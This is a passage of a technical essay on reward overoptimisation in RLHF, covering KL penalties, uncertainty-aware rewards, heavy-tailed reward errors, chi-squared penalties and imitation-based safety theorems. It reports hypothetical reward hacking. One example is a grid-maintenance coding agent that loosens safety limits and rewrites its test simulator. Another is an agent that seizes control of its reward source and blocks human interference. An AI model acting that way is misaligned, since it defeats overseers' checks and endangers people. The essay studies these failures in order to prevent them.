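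For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from the reference model. Each answer started with the same weight because the sampling already reflected the reference model's probabilities. They multiplied each weight by exp(r/β), rescaled the weights to sum to one, and computed the average gold reward and the KL divergence exactly for the pool. They repeated this over a range of temperatures and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy. They didn't train a language model towards the posterior, so a failure to reach it can't explain the results.

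The pool only approximates the full posterior. Its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats. An answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts will usually be missing from the pool, even if the full posterior at a low temperature would favour it. The approximation also gets rougher as the temperature falls, because the weight concentrates on fewer answers. At 6 nats, it rests on the equivalent of about 20 answers per prompt.

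Within these limits, the peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.1% of the variation in the posterior's peaks, compared with 79.5% for a line in √M and 56.4% for a line in M. The √(log M) line explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n. For the two larger proxy sizes, it explained 98.9% and 97.0% for the posterior. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, the fit dropped to 94.7% for the smallest proxies and 95.3% for the middle size.

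The exact form is less certain than these percentages suggest. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 98.8% for the smallest proxies and did slightly better than the square root with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts.

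### How large a budget the data can support

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a deliberately simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons and then chooses a response within a KL budget of K nats. On average, the gain over the reference model is at most

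σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The K in this formula comes from the budget. A general inequality for KL divergence implies that, for any positive number t,

t·gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t gives an upper bound on the gain that is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). A posterior reaches this bound if its reward is perfect and normally distributed.

The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The developer learns nothing about the rest from the data, so their expected reward is the average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ·√(2·log m) in expectation.

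The two limits are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM). A smaller budget may waste information in the data, and a larger one can't raise the bound. With p = 1%, for example:

| Comparisons | Budget where the limits meet | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 nats | 2.3σ |
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

The useful budget therefore grows like log(pM). Once the dataset is large, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. This provides a basis for choosing the temperature, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't. Aouad and colleagues also prove that well-chosen comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when both the budget and the dataset are large.

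A developer shouldn't take an actual budget from this table. Nobody knows p for a real system, though an error in it matters little, since halving p lowers the budget by at most 0.7 nats. A bigger problem is that rewards in the model are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalise. The gold rewards in the experiment also weren't quite normally distributed. The fits test the peak's height rather than the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the budget rule only indirectly.

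A budget can also be too small. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories. Language models judged the stories during training, and a larger judge provided the gold rating. Lowering the temperature β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale. Even the second model was only about 0.9 nats from the reference model, so these runs had probably not reached their peak. In another experiment, with β = 0.02 and a judge that reasoned before deciding, the gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training.

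### A best guess treated as certain

The bound is flat beyond the budget where the two limits meet, so a shortage of data can explain why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls.

A step in the appendix of Aouad and colleagues' paper suggests what. Suppose the proxy reward of each response is the true posterior mean of its reward, which is its average over everything the reward might be, given the comparisons. Now take any policy π that a developer builds from those comparisons, with no other information about the rewards. Its expected true reward, given the data, is

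Σ π(y)·E[true reward of y | data] = Σ π(y)·(proxy reward of y).

So the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward for every such policy, however far it is from the reference model. A larger budget can't lower the best achievable proxy reward, because every policy allowed before is still allowed. It therefore can't lower the expected true reward either.

In the example with odd answers, the posterior mean for an odd answer is 0.2 instead of 2. With that reward, the average true reward at the four temperatures is 0.21, 0.55, 0.84 and 1.00, so it never falls. The reward model wrongly scored an odd answer as if its most favourable reading were certain.

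The usual formula for π* is Bayesian about outputs but not about the reward. It starts from a prior over outputs, then treats a single fitted score as the true quality of each one. A defender of the posterior can fairly reply that the fault is in the reward, and that the same formula with a better reward wouldn't overoptimise. But then the KL penalty is less needed, because much of its value as a safeguard comes from compensating for uncertainty that the reward omits. It compensates crudely, since a single temperature discounts reliable and unreliable scores alike.

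The equality holds only on average over possible true rewards, and only if the developer has the right prior over rewards and the right model of how people produce labels. Nobody has either for a large reward model, so a developer who tries to compute the posterior mean may still be overconfident.

### Rewards that allow for doubt

Applying Bayes' rule again doesn't help. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) took Korbak and colleagues' definition of the evidence, in which an output is "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), and averaged it over an uncertain reward. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the result is the ordinary posterior with an effective reward of μ + s²/(2β). Greater uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, which is the same optimism bias as in the gambling agent example.

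Hahami and colleagues also derive a pessimistic version, in which an adversary can make the reward worse than the developer believes but incurs a penalty of β for each nat of departure from those beliefs. The effective reward is μ − s²/(2β). The table compares a familiar answer (mean 1, standard deviation 0.1) with an unfamiliar one (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.5) at β = 0.1.

| Reward used | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer | Factor by which the odds shift |
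|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on "optimal" | 1.05 | 2.15 | 60,000 towards the unfamiliar |
| Posterior mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.7 towards the familiar |
| Pessimistic | 0.95 | −0.35 | 440,000 towards the familiar |

Several existing methods are versions of the pessimistic rule. They train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores. The exact pessimistic reward approaches the ensemble's mean score as β grows very large, and its lowest score as β approaches 0. When rewards are normally distributed, the rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

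The variance formula can penalize uncertainty much too heavily at low temperatures. Halving β doubles the weight of the mean in the exponent but quadruples the weight of the variance, so as β falls, the posterior eventually concentrates on the answers with the most certain scores, even if those scores are mediocre. Hahami and colleagues note that the formula can give a lower reward than any model in the ensemble. They use the same β for the KL penalty and for the adversary, but say the two need not match.

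If a developer knew the posterior mean, pessimism would lower the expected true reward. Pessimism makes sense for a developer who distrusts the uncertainty estimates or cares more about avoiding bad answers than finding excellent ones.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) changes the penalty instead of the reward. Suppose the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's outputs is ε². A group of outputs that the reference model produces with total probability q can then have an error of up to ε/√q, because rare outputs count for little in the average. A model that produces only that group is K = log(1/q) nats from the reference model, so the error can grow as ε·e^(K/2). With ε = 0.1, it could be 0.27 at 2 nats and 2 at 6 nats. The paper's penalty averages the ratio π/π0 rather than its logarithm, so the penalty also grows exponentially with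 K, and its optimum is no longer π*. The paper proves that best-of-n can get worse beyond some n when the reward is imperfect, and that its own method avoids this however large n becomes.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found that method too conservative in practice and penalised individual answers that look unfamiliar. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. The less accurately the network reproduced a new answer's features, the more they subtracted from that answer's reward. They picked the best of up to 512 answers from a three-billion-parameter language model. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy at 512.

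| Selection by | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty nearly removed the fall on school mathematics. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, so pessimism did not correct a reward that had become misleading. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short one that followed it.

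Choosing less aggressively from the same scores helps less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots by sampling from 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the sampling favored high scores. No single temperature gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest violations under every type of scoring error.

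Some methods have stronger guarantees, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes them as rarely applicable because their way of estimating uncertainty gives little practical guidance for large language models.

### Errors that every judge shares

An ensemble can only reveal doubt where its members disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this misses. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

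σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

Adding judges shrinks the first term, but the second approaches ρσ². In one test with four real reward models, the errors were so strongly correlated that the four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

Disagreement between judges doesn't measure the errors they share. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, their scores look exactly as they would if such answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can distinguish these two cases. A penalty on disagreement therefore doesn't correct the shared errors, and the posterior can still favor answers that every judge overrates.

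Their experiment on school mathematics is consistent with this. Choosing the best of 32 answers by the average score of five judges, rather than by a single judge's score, raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. But the language model solved only 3% of the problems, so the test had little power to detect differences.

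The gold reward can also share errors with the proxies. Raychev and colleagues built their gold judge and their proxies from the same family of models. In one of their story-writing runs, 94% of the stories at the peak of the gold rating began with the same line, so human readers would probably have put the peak earlier.

Fresh human judgements of the optimised model's own outputs can catch errors that all the judges share. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of training a new reward model at intervals. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with new data for each, the final gold reward rises by β·d·log k, where β is again the fitted coefficient. The estimate relies on the coefficients staying the same from stage to stage and the distances adding up, and it must fail when k is very large.

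## Rare, extreme errors in the reward

In the earlier example, the odd answers scored at most two points too high, and the posterior had to move more than a nat from the reference model before those answers lowered its quality. If a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a far smaller move is enough to lower quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some rewards, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

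### Heavy and light tails

The result depends on how often the reference model's outputs get very high rewards. A reward is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−st), as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential, as with financial returns.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t² for every t of at least 1. The average reward is then 2, and one output in a million scores above 1,000. Those outputs have an average reward of 2,000. If a model produces them 1% of the time and otherwise keeps the old relative probabilities, its average reward is 0.01·2,000 + 0.99·2, or about 22. The divergence from the reference model is

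0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log 0.99 ≈ 0.08 nats.

Higher thresholds give an even better bargain.

| Outputs made more likely | Old probability | New probability | Average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 22 | 0.08 nats |
| Reward above 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10,000 | 202 | 0.002 nats |
| Reward above 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 2,002 | 0.00003 nats |

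The gain is much smaller when the reward has a light tail. If the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), the average reward is 1 and one output in a million scores above 13.8. Producing those outputs 1% of the time also results in a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but it raises the average only to 1.14.

The general proof follows the same steps. Giving the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t adds at least about c to the average reward. It also adds about (c/t)·log(1/P) nats of KL divergence from the original model, where P is the probability that the original model gave those outputs. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises, however large c is. The argument applies to language models because a model that writes one token at a time can, in principle, produce any distribution over complete texts.

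All of this can happen without the text getting better. In the first row of the table, the new model differs from the reference model in only 1% of its probability, so if true quality runs from 0 to 1, average quality can change by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when quality is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the divergence goes to zero, regardless of how the errors are related to quality. If quality is heavy-tailed too, the extreme outputs might really be excellent. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presented the result earlier, offers no guarantee in that case.

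"Catastrophic" here describes a model that is no better than before, although the word suggests something worse. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a still earlier post, the name follows "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill entirely but does not become much worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is merely useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure determines which version holds.

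### No posterior to aim at

The theorem proves that some models behave this badly, and with a heavy-tailed reward there is no exact optimum that might do better. Z is infinite at every β, so the formula for π* doesn't define a model. In the example, this happens because exp(t/β) eventually outgrows t² at any temperature. The penalised objective has no maximum either. The models in the table score about 22, 202 and 2,002 after a negligible penalty, and under any KL budget, however small, another model always has a higher average reward.

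Even a light tail doesn't guarantee that a posterior exists at every temperature. If the tail is e^(−t), Z is finite only if β is above 1. A normal distribution's tail falls faster than any exponential, so its Z is always finite.

When there is no optimum, the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing than divergence is to shrink to zero, in which case quality might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget, as Ziegler and colleagues did for story continuations. Once the average reward is very large, a model gets more reward by giving up ordinary quality and using that part of the budget for more extreme hacks.

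### Very large but bounded rewards

A real language model has a maximum output length, so it has finitely many possible outputs, and their rewards have a maximum. The posterior then exists at every temperature, but it may be useless.

Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are poor and earn 0, and 10% are good and earn 1. One answer in a million is gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1,000. At β = 100, gibberish makes up 2% of the posterior, while good answers still make up about 10%, because a reward advantage of 1 multiplies their odds by only 1.01. At β = 50, gibberish makes up 99.8%. Noticeably favouring good answers over poor ones would require a β of around 1 or lower, and by then the posterior would consist almost entirely of gibberish.

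Such errors can look small on the reward model's own scale, since an error of 0.2 at β = 0.01 shifts the odds as much as an error of 1,000 at β = 50.

### When optimising hard is safe

Gao and colleagues' result for independent normal noise extends to other light-tailed errors, as long as they are independent of quality. Write the reward as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. The posterior's weighting then splits into two factors:

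exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β).

If V and X are independent under the reference model, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality. At any temperature, the posterior has the same average quality as it would with a perfect reward, and the errors only add to its KL divergence. As β falls, average quality rises towards the best the reference model can produce. Kwa and colleagues prove that it rises without limit if quality has no upper bound. For the posterior to exist at every positive β, the tails must fall faster than every exponential. If quality and error are both normal with the same spread, then for any KL budget the posterior gains 71% as much quality as it would with a perfect reward.

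The effect of filtering outputs by reward also depends on the errors' tail. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, nearly every output that passes a very high threshold does so because of an error, so the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the reference model's average. If the errors' tail falls faster than every exponential and quality is unbounded, the average quality of the kept outputs grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore advises against optimising too hard when errors are heavy-tailed, but recommends going "full speed ahead" when they are light-tailed.

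### Errors that depend on quality

The permissive half of that rule needs independence, which Kwa and colleagues think fails in practice. They also show that some natural weaker assumptions aren't enough. In their counterexample, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model scores all other answers exactly. A reward above 6 then comes from a middling answer more than a million times as often as from an answer that deserves it. Raising the threshold further leaves average quality near 1 instead of increasing it without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the middling answers reach a high threshold more easily.)

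Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why quality rose and then fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, even though open reward models look light-tailed. The features that a reward model overrates may be ones that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find such errors in open models.

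For heavy-tailed error, the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* makes no assumption about how error and quality are related, so it applies even when they are not independent. For light-tailed error, the outcome without independence depends on what the highest-scoring mistakes are like. One participant in the paper's discussion concluded that without independence we can predict effectively nothing, which is reasonable only for light tails.

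### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to the text a reward model would score in training. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

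Sampling is unlikely to catch very rare outputs. If a reward model scored one output in a million at 1,000, a sample of 16,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including one. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran a search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's text, and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires, though it covered only a tiny part of the space of sequences.

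Later work has not contradicted this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to stretch the rewards artificially or attack the reward model with chosen tokens. The evidence therefore supports catastrophic Goodhart more as a warning about future rewards than as a description of current ones. For example, an agent rewarded with trading profits would have a heavy-tailed reward from the start.

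Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on human feedback works. The penalty gives no protection if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, and may give too little if they are light-tailed but depend on quality.

### Bounding the reward

The simplest fix is to cap the reward. In the gibberish example, a cap of 1 gives gibberish the same reward as good answers. Gibberish then keeps its prior odds of 1 to 100,000 against good answers at every temperature, and the posterior becomes useful again.

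A cap guarantees that the posterior exists, but it can discard information. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with capped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 when training agents on Atari games, but this does less harm because the score was never exactly what they wanted.

Capping also doesn't correct rare mistakes below the cap. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the odds can shift by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

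### Chi-squared penalties

A different penalty can limit this growth. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π0) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of π(y)/π0(y), minus 1.

The penalty in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* is of this kind. It is far larger than the KL penalty when a very rare output becomes common. The three changes in the table of thresholds have KL divergences that shrink towards zero, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100, 10,000 and 1 million.

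With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the optimum is

π(y) = π0(y)·max(0, r(y) − t)/β,

where t makes the probabilities sum to one. An output's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above t instead of exponentially. The effect on the uncapped gibberish example is dramatic.

| Penalty | Poor | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 100 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| KL, β = 50 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 99.8% |
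| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 81% | 19% | 0.1% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.001 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A sensible choice of β now exists, but the developer still has to make it. The optimum is no longer a Bayesian posterior, since it can give zero probability to outputs that the reference model produces. Two answers with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, unless both drop to zero probability, so the change does not correct inherited biases.

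*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in DPO. If rewards range from 0 to R, the exact optimum multiplies any output's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, or 11 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

A small example shows the benefit of the combined penalty. A safe answer, worth 0.5, has half of the reference model's probability, and a worthless answer has nearly all the rest. Two rare answers, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may rate the bad one highest. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.1 gives the bad answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26.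 With the combined penalty, the bad answer appears about 3% of the time and the average true reward is 0.47.

χPO also has a general guarantee. With a suitable β, its shortfall relative to any chosen policy π is at most of order √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference model. The model does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover well, although it may miss excellent answers that the data hardly cover. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a network able to represent the optimum. It also hides a constant that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

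Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising posts, using a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the win rates for χPO and DPO were essentially the same after one pass through the data (56.5% and 55.8%), but after four passes they were 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% of the time and DPO 0.5%. Some of this gap is expected, because the same β gives χPO a stronger total penalty. In practice, a badly chosen setting does much less damage with χPO than with DPO.

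Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that doesn't need bounded rewards. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c on the reference model's outputs. If we measure each gain over the reference model in standard deviations of that reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/c)·[proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any true gain. A developer can estimate the bound and reject a model that fails it, but it may be that no model passes. The theorem also requires both rewards to have finite variance. The 1/t² reward has infinite variance, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it, even with a chi-squared penalty.

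In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, the reference model had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty cut this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. For agents that act over many steps, the type of divergence mattered less than what it was measured on. In a simulation of insulin dosing, neither penalty helped when it measured divergence only in the doses chosen at each moment, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Both helped greatly when they measured divergence in the situations the policies reached.

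Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to Rényi divergences, a family whose order-2 member is log(1 + χ²). They prove that bounding any such divergence of order above 1 also bounds the gain in proxy reward when the tail falls like exp(−t^θ), even if θ is below 1, which makes the tail heavy. This bound doesn't show that true quality improves.

### Catastrophe without extreme rewards

Even a bounded reward can lead to disaster if an agent optimises it completely. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that depend only on outcomes, with true rewards between −1 and 1. In a predictable environment, a perfect optimiser picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward, whether its lead over the next outcome is 1,000 or 0.001, so the size of the error no longer matters.

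Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and rewrites the simulator to keep the tests passing. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is what an agent achieves with no knowledge of its environment or the true reward, and the lower one is what a skilled agent achieves while pursuing an unrelated goal. They derive a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain for performance to stay above the threshold. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments,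 with which a skilled agent could bring about any particular outcome. The bound is 1/p times a factor that grows as good outcomes get rarer. If the threshold is 0.5, the lower baseline is about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes.

That is a modest amount of data. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare or p is astronomically small. The main theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely lowers the requirement, but they assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable in each environment.

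Another theorem supports a KL penalty. The penalty is for departing from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, so the exact solution is a posterior over policies. If those policies sometimes differ in true value, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and temperature beat the uninformed baseline. But the theorem doesn't show how to find that temperature or whether a developer's own proxy is good enough. Even a small KL budget can allow bad behaviour if the behaviour is simple.

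## A simulated teacher that learned to say nothing

Simple behaviour uses little of a KL budget partly because of how the reference model learns. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training text. In a situation unlike any in that text, the text leaves it uncertain what they would do, so the model gives some probability to acts they would never commit. Sampling from the model rarely produces such an act, but training on a reward can select for it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument as a theorem and illustrates it with a small experiment. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

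The theorem assumes that the people being imitated are trustworthy, at least in the sense that they avoid the outcomes the developer fears. It also assumes that the reference model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of them and that training finds the best policy within the budget.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Let τ be the people's own distribution over actions. A developer wants to keep the trained model π close to τ, but only has the imitator π0. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so π can be far from τ even if π is close to π0 and π0 is close to τ.

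Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. Suppose the people (τ) always act safely, while the imitator (π0) acts harmfully 1% of the time. Then KL(τ‖π0) is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the trained model (π) is identical to the imitator, KL(π‖π0) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes does what the people never do.

An optimiser can also go much further than copying the imitator. If harmful acts earn the most reward, it can commit them every time within a budget of log 100, or 4.6 nats, whereas any finite budget measured from the people themselves would rule them out completely.

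Learning to imitate makes KL(τ‖π0) small, but this KL averages over the people's actions, so it barely changes if π0 gives a little probability to things they never do. The KL penalty averages over what the trained model does, and by then the probability π0 gives to those things is what matters.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Cohen and colleagues work out how much probability a careful imitator would waste in this way. Their answer is for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

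The idea is to consider every computer program that predicts what comes next. An n-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n coin flips would spell it out, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. The overall prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

Description length gives "simple" an exact meaning. The description length of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description because a brief loop can print them, while the results of a million coin flips usually take about a million bits. Switching programming languages changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

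Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, which isn't computable, as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if something goes wrong even in this model, developers should worry about real systems as those become more careful and open-minded.

### After the first surprise

Suppose the imitator has watched people act for a long time, and then an event E happens for the first time. The theorem shows that at least one policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward from that point on is close to the imitator, with a KL divergence no larger than roughly the number of bits it takes to describe the event and the reward.

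The proof builds this policy out of the imitator's own hypotheses. Take any program in the imitator's collection and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then searches for actions that earn a high reward. The variant needs some extra code:

- a description of the event E
- a description of the reward
- a number that tells the search when it has found a good enough policy
- a fixed amount of code for the search itself.

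Let Δ be the total number of extra bits. The variant then starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original program. Until E happens, the two programs make exactly the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between them. Every program in the collection has such a variant. When E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same reward-seeking behaviour. If π_E is that behaviour, then for any sequence of actions

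π0(actions) ≥ 2^−Δ·π_E(actions), and so KL(π_E‖π0) ≤ Δ·log 2 nats.

One bit is worth log 2, or about 0.69 nats. (The paper's statement of the theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

For example, if Δ is 30 bits, the variants hold at least a billionth of the weight, and switching to reward-seeking takes at most 21 nats. About 10 nats would be enough to switch half of the time.

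The bound doesn't depend on what the people would do after E. Even if they would never behave like π_E, the imitator couldn't have learned this from anything they did before E. The optimiser also doesn't have to use any of its budget early, because it can copy the imitator exactly until something simple and new happens.

The theorem concerns high reward, and it is a separate assumption that high reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a real-world agent that could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever issues the reward and stopping people from interfering. They think it fairly plausible that only such strategies achieve nearly maximal reward permanently. The reward itself also adds few bits to the description length, because "add up the rewards" is a very short description.

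The fixed amount of code is harder to dismiss. It has to implement a search through possible actions, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Even a compact program could take 1,000 bits, or 690 nats, though Cohen and colleagues call it small. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a budget as tight as Ziegler and colleagues' 6 or 10 nats would fail. The theorem is more worrying for agents that run for a long time, because its budget covers the agent's whole run. Spread over a million tokens, 690 nats is 0.0007 nats per token.

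This argument depends on the optimiser. An imitator that gives reward-seeking a one-in-a-billion probability will almost never do it when simply sampled. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would itself pose an extinction risk, and argues that each one fails.

### Why more data helps so little

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger budget doesn't automatically become safe as the imitator learns more about the people it imitates. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

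They prove that this improvement is extremely slow. The description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only one kind of event, reaching a particular step for the first time. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a future step that is simple to describe.

Powers of two show how slowly the safe budget can grow. After a trillion steps, the next power of two is 2⁴⁰, about 10% further on. After a trillion trillion steps, it is 2⁸⁰. Describing the exponent 80 takes only about one bit more than describing 40, so squaring the amount of data raises the safe budget by less than a nat. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, where the useful budget grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the same change would add about 28 nats.

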